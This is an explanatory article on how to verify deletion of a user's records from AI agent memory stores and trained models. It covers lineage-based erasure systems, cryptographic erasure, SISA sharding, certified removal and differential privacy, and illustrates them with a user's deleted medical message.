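With Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, and key-fact summaries, questions recovered the code in 21% of cases, both when the researchers deleted nothing and when they scrubbed only the raw messages. For GPT-4o-mini, the recovery rate after scrubbing only the raw messages was 22%. With one-sentence summaries, Gemma's rate was 19%. Each of the three methods that also dealt with the summaries reduced the rate to zero.

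The figure is only about 20% because the summaries had already dropped most of the codes. Summarising into key facts cut extraction by about 60% before anyone asked for deletion. But a summariser is more likely to keep a past depression treatment at a clinic the user wants to avoid than a random code, so the rate for secrets like Mara's could easily be higher than 20%. The experiment would have trouble measuring that rate because it counts only exact copies of the code. If a summary turned "depression" into "mental health history", an exact match would miss it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not look for traces in embeddings or caches.

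The deletion test found no failures, but it used only 50 chat histories, while the main extraction results come from 500. If each history counts as one trial, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, only true failure rates above about 6%. Treating all 150 codes as independent trials would lower this bound to about 2%, but three codes in one history are unlikely to be fully independent. A provider with a million deletion requests would want a much larger test before promising that none had failed.

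### Hidden, overwritten and unreadable

An operator or a thief can bypass the agent and read the storage directly, so protection against them depends on how the software deletes records. Logical deletion marks an entry so that the software no longer returns it. Overwriting replaces the stored bytes. Cryptographic erasure leaves the encrypted bytes in place and destroys the key needed to read them.

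SurrealDB's *Forgetting memories*, the documentation for a commercial agent memory product, describes logical deletion as the default. A developer sends a description such as "anything about my old job", and the software expires the closest matches. The agent stops using those entries, and even a query of the store as it stood at an earlier date doesn't return them. They stay in storage so that an auditor can see what the agent retired and when. The command's reply gives the number of expired entries under the label "deleted".

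To remove the content, the developer has to add the setting "purge: true", which permanently deletes the matching entries, their history and the linked pieces of conversation. Deleting with or without this setting keeps the content from a user who asks for it, but only a purge keeps it from an operator who reads the memory tables. Even after a purge, the product keeps separate logs of what the agent retrieved, decided and replied, under their own retention rules. If one of those logs holds message 6, which mentions Mara's treatment, the operator can still find it.

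The software also follows summaries derived from a purged entry, but only through four steps. Message 5 reached Mara's profile in two steps. An assistant that rewrote the profile every week from the previous version could exceed the four-step limit within a month.

Overwriting a record on disk may leave old data behind. Chandramouli and Hibbard use "clear" to mean overwriting data through the ordinary read and write commands, which they consider adequate against someone who uses simple recovery techniques through the same interface. But flash drives move data around among spare cells that those commands can't reach. They give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage that offers the user only 900, where old data may remain anywhere in the full 1,024. They advise against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times, sometimes as many as 39, because it adds very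 little protection. To "purge" a drive, in their sense, is to use its built-in sanitize commands or similar means so that even an advanced laboratory can't recover the data, while keeping the drive usable. To "destroy" a drive is to burn, melt or shred it.

These methods mostly work on whole drives, and message 5 shares its drive with the rest of Mara's history and probably with other people's. According to the same source, partial sanitization is hard to verify because sensitive data may have spilled into areas the operator didn't target. Cryptographic erasure suits a single message better. If the software encrypts message 5 with a key used only for that message before writing it anywhere, destroying the key makes every copy, including those in backups, unreadable in a fraction of a second. For cloud storage, where the customer has no access to the physical drives, this may be the only workable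 way to purge data.

The method works only if the software encrypted the data before it first reached the disk and the operator destroys every copy of the key, including any in a backup or held by a third party. A provider that backs up its keys along with its data can undo the erasure by restoring the backup. The key must also cover exactly the data to be erased. If one key protects Mara's whole account, destroying it erases everything she ever told the assistant. If message 5 has its own key, the summary is probably encrypted under another one and would stay readable, because the software decrypted the message to write the summary and then saved the summary as a new entry.

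Chandramouli and Hibbard separate verification, which checks that the erasure completed, from validation, which decides whether the target data is beyond recovery. In one of their examples, an erasure succeeds but should still fail validation because the operator chose too narrow a target. Deleting message 5 but leaving the summary is the same mistake. A log entry showing that the database removed a row counts only as verification. For whole drives, they consider sampling the contents afterwards unnecessary unless the organisation requires it. For an agent's memory, sampling is worthwhile because the main doubt is whether the deletion covered every copy.

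### What a pass leaves open

A pass covers only the copies the tester looked for, on the day of the test. SurrealDB warns that if a later conversation mentions the same information, the software may create a new memory of it. A confirmation email from the Eastfield clinic that mentions Mara's previous provider could bring back part of message 5 even if the deletion worked correctly. A thief who took an encrypted copy last year also still has it, and that copy is only as safe as the encryption and the key.

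The observer may also infer the secret without any copy of it. Suppose Mara had mentioned in another message that she takes an antidepressant. Anyone who read that could guess the treatment, however thoroughly the provider had erased message 5. If the never-told account contains the same message, the observer will guess right there too, so the comparison will not count the guess as a failure of the deletion. BEMULA includes similar requests, where a user asks the agent to forget something it could infer from other facts, such as how long she has lived at her address. Xie and colleagues accept either deleting the underlying facts or keeping them and suppressing the conclusion. Suppression would satisfy a user in the chat window, but an operator could still infer the conclusion from the stored facts.

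A pass also doesn't show that the record has stopped affecting what the agent does. Suppose the assistant keeps a numerical rating for each clinic, and message 5 lowered Northgate's from 0.6 to 0.2. The provider then destroys every text and embedding that mentions the treatment, along with the backups. Nobody could recover a diagnosis from the number 0.2, even with forensic tools, but the assistant would still send Mara to Eastfield because Northgate's rating would still be low.

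## Tracing what a record has influenced

Whether Northgate's rating of 0.2 counts as a remnant of message 5 depends on what it means for a message to influence an agent. A record has historical influence on a memory if the record, or something derived from it, was used to make that memory. It has present influence if the agent would act differently now had the record said something else, which the causal standard forbids. Message 5 has both kinds of influence, because it lowered the rating, and the assistant would be readier to suggest Northgate if Mara had written about the weather instead.

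A record can influence an outcome even if removing it would leave the outcome unchanged. Suppose Mara had already said in message 3 that she would rather not go back to Northgate, and only gave the reason in message 5. Both messages feed the session summary, and through it the profile line "Looking for a clinic other than Northgate". Without message 5, the summary would not mention depression, but the profile line would probably read the same and the assistant would still book Eastfield. The line would also read the same without message 3, and would disappear only if both messages were removed. An engineer who removed one message at a time and checked the bookings would conclude that neither had any influence, although both shaped the profile.

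### Two messages, one preference

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In their usual example, two vandals' rocks hit a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. On the simplest counterfactual theory, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, so neither throw caused the shattering. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that each throw did. Knowing about either throw is enough to predict and explain the shattering, a harder throw by either vandal would have broken the window more forcefully, and no judge would accept "I didn't do it" from one vandal because the other was there. Schaffer also discusses the philosopher Louis Loeb's case of a man who recalls an acquaintance's name just as a friend whispers it. The whisper would have been enough, but the man still remembered the name. Similarly, message 5 is part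 of the reason for the profile's content, even though message 3 would have been enough.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory, thought cases like the two rocks were poor tests because people have no clear judgement about them. His later theory is more useful here. It covers what would have followed if the first event had happened differently, as well as if it had not happened. In one of his examples, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer, advance. If the major had shouted something else, the soldiers would have done something else, but changing the sergeant's order would have made no difference.

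An assistant that trusts a user's latest statement treats message 5 as the major's order. If Mara had praised Northgate in message 5, the profile would now favour the clinic. Praise in message 3 would have had no effect, because message 5 came later. Leaving out message 5 would not change the profile line, since message 3 also supports it, but rewriting message 5 could reverse the line. This is why the causal standard compares every pair of possible contents. If the provider deletes message 5 and keeps the old line, the line fails the standard, because it still depends on what Mara wrote in message 5. If the software writes the line again from message 3, it passes, even if the new line is identical.

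A record can also still have influence when no surviving memory came from it. Suppose the store held the entry "Northgate is her usual clinic", and the assistant replaced it with "Avoids Northgate" after reading message 5. The provider later deletes the new entry and everything derived from it. Nothing that remains came from message 5, but the old entry is missing because of it, so the assistant suggests Northgate less often than it otherwise would.

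Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the word "cause" covers two relations, production and dependence. One event produces another by helping to bring it about through a chain of intermediate events. An event depends on another if it would not have happened without it. In one of his examples, Billy, a fighter pilot, shoots down an enemy who would otherwise have shot down Suzy's bomber, hundreds of miles from Suzy and without her knowledge. Her bombing depends on Billy's shot, although no chain of events connects the two. The causal standard is about dependence, while lineage, the recorded chain from a record to the memories written from it, tracks production. A complete lineage would therefore lead from message 5 to the profile line but not to the missing entry.

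### How DeLLM follows the context

Ohrimenko built DeLLM, a system that sits between a user and a language model and keeps a lineage of their conversation. The lineage is based on something the software can observe, which is the messages it gave the model before each reply. For a reply $m$, $\mathrm{context}(m)$ is the set of those messages. Conversely, for a message $m$, $\mathrm{context}^{-1}(m)$ is the set of replies that the model wrote with $m$ in its context.

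A message taints a reply if it was in the reply's context, or in the context of something that was in the reply's context, and so on through any number of steps. The dependence set of a message contains the message and every reply it has tainted:

$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' \in \mathrm{context}^{-1}(m)} \mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

The worked example is the conversation about living in Paris, which has eight messages. The user names the city in message 1, and the even-numbered messages are the model's replies, with these contexts:

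| Reply | Messages in its context |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 3 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 1, 7 |

The model wrote replies 2, 4 and 8 with message 1 in its context. None of those three replies appeared in a later context, so the search stops there, and deleting message 1 requires deleting 2, 4 and 8 too. Message 6 can stay because the model wrote it from message 5 alone. If the software had put the whole conversation into every context, as many chatbots do, message 1 would have influenced message 6 too, and every reply would have to be deleted. The number of deletions therefore depends on which messages the software included in the context when the model wrote each reply.

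DeLLM keeps that number small by starting a fresh session for each user message and fetching at most five similar earlier messages. It stores the conversation as a graph with an arrow from each message in a context to the reply. When the user asks for a deletion, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the arrows and removes everything it reaches. By default it does not save the deletion request, which suits the counterfactual standard because the never-saw twin receives no request.

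In Mara's case, arrows would run from message 5 to three items: message 6, the saved fact and the session summary. Another arrow would run from the summary to the profile line. The saved fact and the profile line would each have an arrow to message 12, which reports the booking. DeLLM handles only messages, but Ohrimenko suggests adding summaries to the graph as derived messages and rewriting them from the remaining sources.

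In one test, 100 invented people each told the system ten facts about themselves and then asked it to remove one. The comparison system kept the whole conversation in its context and was instructed to remove whatever the user asked. After the request, it still correctly answered 96% of questions about the removed facts with one small OpenAI model and 98.5% with another. DeLLM answered 2.5% with either model, and a model with no memory answered 1% and 1.7%. In a second test, which used 40 facts about two fictitious authors, DeLLM answered 27.5% and 37.5% of the questions after deletion, close to the 32.5% and 35% that the model without memory scored by guessing. Accuracy on facts that users had not asked to remove stayed the same or rose slightly.

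Before any deletion, DeLLM scored 79% and 69% on questions about long recorded conversations, against 84% and 76% for models that could read everything. It scored lower because the answer was sometimes in a message it had not fetched. It did better than the full-context system on the facts about authors, so a short context does not always reduce accuracy. The deletion requests in these tests specified exactly which statement to remove, which real users often don't do.

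The definition behind DeLLM requires only that the model never again receives a deleted message as context, so logical deletion satisfies it. If the operator marks message 5 and everything it tainted as unavailable without erasing them, the assistant's replies can meet the causal standard, but anyone who reads the database can still learn about the depression treatment. A provider that claims to delete along the lineage should say whether it erases the entries or hides them.

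DeLLM also draws no arrows into the user's own messages. In Ohrimenko's example, "I live in Paris" and "I usually run next to river Seine" both reveal the city, but the graph does not connect them. Deleting message 5 would likewise leave message 3, where Mara states the same preference. Keeping message 3 seems right if she wanted only the medical reason removed, but the rule is less clearly right when a user's message responds to a tainted reply. If Mara had answered message 6 with "Yes, because of the treatment", DeLLM would treat her answer as a new source, unconnected to message 6.

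### How LinEra makes derived memories unreadable

Ameur and colleagues use the same idea in a system called LinEra, but they protect the stored files as well as the replies. Each derived memory has parents, while sources, such as messages and tool results, have none. Under their "sound rule", a memory's parents are everything whose text was in the context when the model wrote it, including the new messages, the earlier turns shown with them and every stored memory that a search returned. The closure of a source $s$, written $\mathrm{Cl}(s)$, is $s$ and everything descended from it.

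They prove that everything outside the closure is a function of the other sources, the model's weights and the model's random choices. The proof goes through the memories in the order they were created. An object outside the closure of message 5 is either a source or a derived memory. If it is a source, it is some other message. If it is a derived memory, none of its parents is in the closure, because otherwise it would be too. The model wrote it from a context containing exactly those parents, and by the previous steps none of them depends on message 5. The model's output depends only on the context, the weights and the random choices, so the new memory does not depend on message 5 either. The proof requires knowing what was in the model's context, but not how the model used it.

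This is close to the causal standard for the memories that survive a deletion. If message 5 had said something else and the other messages had stayed the same, the surviving memories would contain the same text. Ameur and colleagues also assume that the sources are independent of one another, which lets them conclude that the surviving memories reveal nothing about a deleted source. Mara's messages are not independent, since message 3 expresses the same dislike as message 5. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that if a user repeats a door code in another message, forgetting one message does not forget the code.

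The proof also takes the lineage as given, but in a working system a record's content can affect the lineage. When Mara asks about clinics, the search retrieves the Northgate fact, so every memory the assistant writes from that context joins the closure of message 5. If message 5 had been about her cat, the search would not have retrieved it, and the same memories would have survived its deletion. Someone who noticed that all the notes about clinics were gone could therefore guess the subject of the deleted message. The result covers the content of the surviving memories but not which memories survive, so it does not guarantee that the older entry message 5 displaced will be restored.

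LinEra enforces the closure with encryption. A separate key for each entry would leave the summary readable, so LinEra computes the key of each derived memory from the keys of its parents:

$$k_d = \mathrm{HKDF}\big(k_{p_1}\,\|\,\cdots\,\|\,k_{p_m}\,\|\,F(S,t_d)\big)$$

HKDF is a standard function that mixes its inputs into a new key. The formula leaves out a fixed label. The parents' keys are $k_{p_1}$ to $k_{p_m}$. The last input comes from a master secret $S$ and the memory's own tag $t_d$, which lets a user delete one wrong fact without touching its parents. The key of a source is $F(S,t_s)$.

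To forget message 5, the software "punctures" the master secret, replacing it with a new one that yields every source key except that of message 5. Without that key, nobody can compute the key of the summary, and without the summary's key, nobody can compute the key of the profile line. The summary and the profile line become unreadable in every file and backup, so the software does not have to find the copies. The search index similarly stores embeddings in encrypted blocks whose keys depend on every entry in the block. After a deletion, the software rebuilds the block without the erased entries.

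Ameur and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who later obtains every file ever written and the current master secret learns nothing about the content of the closure. The proof does not cover the model's weights, anything in working memory at the moment of deletion, or copies that left the system earlier. The lineage stays unencrypted, so a thief could see that the deleted message existed and how many memories descended from it.

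### Recovering planted secrets

To test the scheme, the researchers replayed LoCoMo, a set of very long two-person conversations, while a language model wrote summaries and facts. In a quarter of the sessions, they added a message such as "my new apartment door code is 28352", with an invented name for the building manager. They then deleted those messages and simulated an attacker who held every file and the current keys. The attacker searched for the secret in readable text and in the raw bytes of the files, tried to identify it from embeddings, and looked for its topic in memories written by a model that had seen it. A secret counted as recovered if any attempt worked.

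| Deletion scheme | Recovered, smaller writer (35 secrets) | Objects erased, smaller writer | Recovered, larger writer (71 secrets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deletion | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| A separate key for each object, or for each period | 22 | 35 | 67 |
| LinEra, with parents guessed from similarity | 3 | 56 | 13 |
| LinEra, with everything seen as a parent | 0 | 526 | 0 |

With separate keys, everything the attacker recovered came from the model's own notes. The smaller writer, with 1.5 billion weights, copied the exact secret into a note for 14 of the 35 messages. The larger one, with 7 billion, did so for 60 of 71. This kind of leak may well grow as models improve, because better models take better notes.

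The zeros are less surprising than they look, because LinEra erases every memory written with the secret in view, and the attacker had little chance of finding it in notes whose writer had never seen it. The result is a useful check that the software does what the proof requires, but it does not show that a real product would record every parent. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limit in *AfterDeleteBench*. After they deleted only the original message, one direct question recovered the secret from a small open model in about two thirds of cases, and never from a matched agent that had not seen it. When they also removed or rebuilt every summary whose recorded sources included the message, recovery fell to zero. They call this an idealised upper bound because their benchmark records the sources of every summary, which a working memory system may not do.

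### What the guarantee costs

With everything seen as a parent, LinEra erased 526 objects to remove 35 secrets. Most of those objects had nothing to do with a door code and had only shared a context with one. The loss follows from a short calculation. Suppose users delete each message with probability $p$, independently, and the agent wrote a memory from $f$ messages, counting those it reached through earlier summaries. The memory survives only if all $f$ messages do, which has probability $(1-p)^f$, so the expected share of memories erased is

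$$1-(1-p)^f$$

If users delete 1% of their messages, a memory written from 4 messages is lost with probability $1-0.99^4$, or about 4%. For a memory written from 100 messages, the probability is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

When the larger writer in Ameur and colleagues' tests wrote facts from windows of four consecutive turns, each memory came from an average of 3.8 messages, and deleting 1% of the turns erased 3.8% of the memories, as the formula predicts. When it summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, the average was 181.5 messages, and deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the memories.

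Putting the average of 181.5 into the formula gives about 84%, which is too high because the number of messages behind each memory varies widely. If one memory came from a single message and another from 199, the average would be 100 and the formula would give 63%, but the expected losses would be 1% and 86%, which average about 44%. Applying the formula to each memory and averaging the results gives 77.2%. The remaining gap may be chance, because the measurement averages only three random draws and one early message can influence hundreds of memories. Real users don't delete at random. If the messages they regret cluster in a few sessions, the losses will overlap and the total will be smaller.

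By default, mem0 shows its fact extractor the last ten messages, so under the sound rule almost every later memory descends from a deleted one and must be deleted too. In a run with six messages, deleting two of them left 1 of 11 memories. In a run with 60 messages, 3 of 130 survived.

Erasing this much, like a full wipe, can pass the causal standard and still fail the counterfactual one. After 1% of the turns were deleted, the session writer's score for overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100 on 1,323 questions whose evidence had survived.

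One repair is to have the model summarise the affected sessions again from what remains. This took 169 model calls and 19 minutes on one graphics processor, and it brought the score back to 27.9. For Mara, the assistant would discard the first session's summary and write a new one from messages 1 to 4, leaving out message 6 because it is a product of message 5. The new summary would include her work stress if she had mentioned it in those messages, and her preference about clinics only if she had stated it in message 3.

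Keeping contexts small avoids most of the loss. The four-turn writer scored 31.8 before any deletion, better than the session writer, and 30.7 after losing 1% of the turns. Part of that advantage may be specific to small models, which lose a lot when they summarise long passages, and the researchers tested no model above 7 billion weights. Small windows also make careless deletion more dangerous. In one comparison where each object had its own key, the smallest model, working with two-turn windows, copied enough into its notes for the attacker to recover all 11 secrets, compared with 7 when it worked with whole sessions.

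### Guessing instead of recording

The third row of the table shows an attempt to limit the damage by deleting only the memories that a record influenced. For each derived memory, the software guessed the parents by taking the three items in the context whose embeddings were closest to it. This erased 56 objects instead of 526 and never leaked an exact secret, but it left the topic of 3 secrets readable with the smaller writer and 13 with the larger one. The misses happened when the model had folded the planted message into a summary of other things, so the summary no longer resembled the message. With four-turn windows the method missed nothing, but it was selecting three of only about four items, which was most of the context.

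Deleting by similarity to the user's request fails for much the same reason. Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with software that removed every message whose similarity to the request passed a threshold. At one setting, the model could still answer 9% of questions about removed facts and had lost 14% of the facts it should have kept. A looser setting matched DeLLM's deletion but reduced accuracy on the facts to keep from 100% to 25.8%. No single threshold suited different kinds of conversation. *MemCut* (2026), a study of secrets in agents' long-term memory, found that the facts an attacker recovered most often after clean-up were usually those that depended on a chain of relations between people and firms. The stored evidence named the right people and firms but did not use the words of the request, so a similarity search may have missed it.

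A record can even survive in pieces that look harmless. Saleh and colleagues stored a code as three labelled parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. A search for the complete code would have found nothing, but three models rebuilt it exactly in 62% to 99% of cases. A lineage that recorded where the parts came from would have identified all of them.

Software could guess more carefully by measuring influence directly. Ohrimenko mentions this as a way to relax DeLLM, by keeping a reply if the deleted message was in its context but did not significantly influence it. The obvious measurement is to leave the message out, run the model again and see whether the output changes. This test fails when the output is overdetermined. Mara's profile line comes out the same without message 3 or without message 5, so the software would keep the line whichever one she deleted.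 Testing every combination of messages would reveal the overlap, but a derived memory in LoCoMo had about 25 parents on average, and 25 items have more than 33 million combinations.

So an agent can justifiably claim to have erased everything derived from a record only if its lineage includes everything the model saw. Ameur and colleagues say that a system that guesses at parents should not claim to have erased derived data. Guesses can still help a user decide what to erase. DeLLM could show Mara all the messages it intends to remove and explain why, and she might choose to keep some, knowing the risk. If a provider made the choice for her, it could not honestly call the erasure complete.

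Recording everything is also harder in a product than in an experiment. LinEra's adapter records the searches that mem0 makes, but it would miss a tool that reads the memory files another way. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) treats how to follow such dependencies reliably as an open question. An operator also can't easily add a lineage afterwards. Ding and colleagues point out that compressing memories into lossy summaries destroys the links a deletion would follow. Ohrimenko could not use DeLLM's graph on one set of recorded conversations because nobody had saved which messages each reply depended on.

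An operator without a lineage can still use dates, if the store reliably records when each entry last changed. An entry last changed before message 5 arrived can't have come from it, so deleting everything written or altered since then removes every stored descendant. For Mara, this deletes about a week of notes, but for a user who wants to take back a remark from two years ago, it would delete almost everything the agent has learned since.

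## Exact and certified removal from a trained model

Lineage and dates work on a memory store because the store consists of separate entries, but a model's weights are not divided that way. Suppose the provider trained a new model on a large batch of chats that included Mara's first session, and a month later she asked the provider to forget message 5. Every training step after the one that used message 5 started from weights that the message had already shifted. Researchers working on this problem were the first to define precisely what it means for a system to end up as if it had never seen a record.

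### Why training gives a distribution of models

The natural comparison is with a model trained from scratch on the same data without message 5. But two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the software starts from random weights and feeds in the examples in small random batches, often on parallel processors whose timing varies. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that two models with different weights may therefore have had the same training data. If the provider cleaned its model and it differed from one retrained model, the difference would not prove that the cleaning had failed.

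The comparison has to be between the probabilities of all the models that each procedure could produce. Let $D$ be the training data, $x$ the record, $A$ the training procedure and $M$ the removal procedure. Removal is exact when

$$M(A(D), D, x) \sim A(D \setminus x)$$

The left side is a model trained with the record and then cleaned. The right side is the never-saw twin, a model trained without the record. This is the counterfactual standard applied to the model's weights. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data meets it trivially.

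*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) defines exact removal by the model's outputs rather than its weights. For every input, the cleaned and retrained models must give each answer with the same probability. This requirement is weaker because it looks at one answer at a time, so it would miss a cleaned model whose answers to two questions always agreed when the retrained model's did not. It also leaves out anything that someone could find by examining the weights.

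### Retraining only the part that saw the record

Retraining a large model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, so doing it for every deletion request is impractical. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the work by planning for deletion before training starts, with a method they call SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated).

Suppose a provider has 100,000 training examples. It randomly splits them into 10 shards of 10,000 and trains a separate model on each, and the ten models vote on every answer. It also divides each shard into 5 slices of 2,000. Training on a shard starts with one pass over slice 1, continues with one pass over slices 1 and 2, and so on until a final pass over all five. The provider saves a copy of the weights after each stage. Training on one shard takes 2,000 + 4,000 + 6,000 + 8,000 + 10,000 = 30,000 example reads, so all ten take 300,000. Training a single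 ordinary model for three passes over the full data would take the same number.

If message 5 is in slice 4 of shard 7, the other nine models never saw it, and neither did the weights saved after stage 3 of shard 7. The provider deletes the message, loads those weights and repeats stages 4 and 5, reading about 18,000 examples instead of 300,000. The amount depends on the slice:

| Slice containing message 5 | Examples to read again |
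|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 28,000 |
| 3 | 24,000 |
| 4 | 18,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 |

The average is 22,000, so removal is about 13.6 times faster than retraining everything. Sharding alone makes it ten times faster. Slicing multiplies that speedup by 1.36 here, and no number of slices would raise that factor above 1.5 on average.

The advantage shrinks when requests are processed in batches. Ten requests affect 6.5 of the ten shards on average, and thirty affect 9.6. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

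In experiments with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 requests on shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection with 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on other data cut the drop in accuracy to about 2 points, but the guarantee does not cover that other data.

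Removal here is "exact" relative to a twin that is another ten-model system trained the same way, not the single model that the provider might otherwise have built. The provider must also delete the old weights saved after stages 4 and 5, since message 5 influenced both. These models were all classifiers, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still applies the method to image classifiers. A language model built this way would have to run all its separate models for each word it wrote, and each would have learned from only a fraction of the text.

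### Certified removal

A provider that can't afford exact removal can aim for a result that is provably close. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, say that $M$ performs $\varepsilon$-certified removal if, for every set $T$ of possible models, every dataset $D$ and every record $x$ in it,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr[M(A(D), D, x) \in T]}{\Pr[A(D \setminus x) \in T]} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}$$

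Imagine that a coin toss decides whether the provider cleans the old model or retrains without message 5, and that an observer then examines the result. Before looking, she thinks each is equally likely, so her odds are 1 to 1. What she sees multiplies those odds by the ratio in the inequality, which is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the most confident she can become is

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

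At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is about 52.5%, barely better than a coin flip. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it is about 73%, and at $\varepsilon = 3$ it is about 95%, which offers almost no protection. The bound limits how far the model can shift her belief from any starting point. If other evidence had already made her 90% sure that the model once contained message 5, a certificate with $\varepsilon = 1$ would allow her to become at most 96% sure.

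The relaxed form, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified removal, requires the cleaned and retrained models to be $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishable, in the sense Cohen and colleagues use. Guo and colleagues describe $\delta$ as a limit on the probability that the $\varepsilon$ bound fails. This means $\delta$ has to be tiny, because a failure can reveal the whole record. A procedure that retrained perfectly 99% of the time and published the record the other 1% would satisfy the relaxed form with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$, yet it would expose about 100 people over 10,000 requests.

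Guo and colleagues show that it is not enough for the cleaned weights to be close to the retrained ones. Suppose a model has one weight for each feature of the input, and message 5 is the only training example with a particular feature. If the model is trained without message 5, the weight for that feature stays at zero. A removal procedure that shrank the weight from 0.5 to 0.001 would bring the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who saw that the weight was not zero would know that message 5 had been in the training data.

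Their own procedure is for linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. With a penalty on large weights, the training error of such a model forms a bowl, and training finds its single lowest point. Removing one example moves that point slightly. The procedure estimates the new lowest point from the slope and curvature of the new bowl at the old one, then moves the weights there, which is called a Newton step. The step usually lands a little off target, and the error might reveal something about the missing example. So they add a random tilt to the bowl during the original training, large enough to hide the error. When the bowl is exactly quadratic, as in ordinary least-squares regression, the step lands on the new lowest point and no noise is needed.

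The worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of removals, so the provider has to retrain once the total error exceeds what the noise can hide. The number of weights in the model also matters. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) studies models in the same general family that have about as many weights as training examples. For these models, one Newton step cannot remove even a single example while keeping the predictions accurate, but two steps can. The proof does not cover neural networks.

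### Differential privacy

A provider could also train the model so that no single example affects it much. A training procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one example, the probability of producing any given set of models differs by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This is the inequality for certified removal without the removal procedure. A provider that trained this way could respond to Mara's request by leaving the model unchanged, and the result would count as certified removal with the same $\varepsilon$.

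Bourtoule and colleagues reject this because they hold that forgetting means a record has no influence at all. Differential privacy with any $\varepsilon$ above zero leaves some influence, and with $\varepsilon$ at zero the model could learn nothing. Guo and colleagues reply in effect that if the model never memorised the data, there is little to remove. Bourtoule's objection would also apply to Guo's certificate, so the disagreement is over whether a small, proven limit on influence is enough. Differential privacy and the certificate are equally strong at the same $\varepsilon$ against an observer trying to find out about message 5.

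Differential privacy has to hold for everyone's data all the time, while certified removal only has to hold for the records that people ask to remove. Guo and colleagues note that most models trained with differential privacy lose a lot of accuracy even with a large $\varepsilon$. The unit that a privacy guarantee covers also matters. If it covers one message at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound for a conversation of 30 messages is $\varepsilon = 3$, so the observer could be 95% sure that the conversation was in the training data.

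### The same weights with or without the record

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it has unlearned anything. Each training step moves the weights by the average of the pushes from a small batch of examples. For example, if a model has one weight and a batch of three messages pushes it by 3, 1 and 2, with the 3 coming from message 5, the average push is 2. Three other messages that push it by 2.5, 0.5 and 3 have the same average. A provider could search its data for such substitutes, replace every batch that contained message 5, and produce a training log in which message 5 never appears but the final weights are the same. They call this forging and show that it works, up to very small errors at each step, on standard models and datasets.

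Training has been compared to building a castle from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and the one whose brick was used wants it back, the builder can give her the other friend's unused brick and leave the castle standing. Forging is like painting another brick to match hers. The provider could then claim to have unlearned message 5 without changing any weights.

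Removal is therefore a property of the procedure, and a provider can show only that it ran a procedure designed to remove the record. This argument most weakens methods that adjust the weights and then measure how close they come to a retrained model. It applies less to the inequality of Guo and colleagues, whose probabilities already range over all the runs of a procedure, but an auditor holding one finished model can't check that inequality either. Mercuri and colleagues propose a certificate of unlearning, a set of claims with enough information, such as source code, for outsiders to repeat the removal and recompute the guarantee. They consider test results a useful addition but not enough alone. Thudi and colleagues instead suggest verifiable computation, in which the provider supplies a proof that a particular program ran, because an ordinary training log could be forged.

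### Requests that react to the model

Mara made her request after the assistant told her it had booked Eastfield, so what the assistant did influenced what she asked it to delete. Researchers call such requests adaptive, and the early guarantees did not cover them.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that SISA can fail when deletion requests depend on the models' published answers. Suppose a provider has two shards and publishes the answers of both models. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so users can often work out which shard they are in. If everyone in shard 1 then asks for deletion, SISA removes each record correctly but leaves one shard empty and the other full. Retraining from scratch would split the remaining records evenly between the two, so the result doesn't have the same distribution as retraining. Gupta and colleagues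 built working attacks of this general kind on three standard image datasets. To prevent them, they add enough noise to the published answers to keep training's random choices, such as shard assignments, differentially private. They prove that a guarantee for independent requests then extends to adaptive ones, with a somewhat larger $\varepsilon$. Methods that draw their randomness only after the request arrives don't have this problem.

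Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, argue that even a perfect match with retraining can reveal a deleted record. In their example, the "model" is the sum of the numbers in a database, which contains −2, 2 and a third record that is either −1 or 1. The published sum is therefore also −1 or 1. Suppose everyone with a negative number asks for deletion if the sum is negative, leaving only 2, and everyone with a positive number does so otherwise, leaving only −2. The provider retrains exactly, by adding up what is left, and publishes 2 or −2. Someone who sees only that final number, but knows how people tend to react, can tell whether the deleted third record was −1 or 1, because that record determined the first sum and so who asked for deletion.

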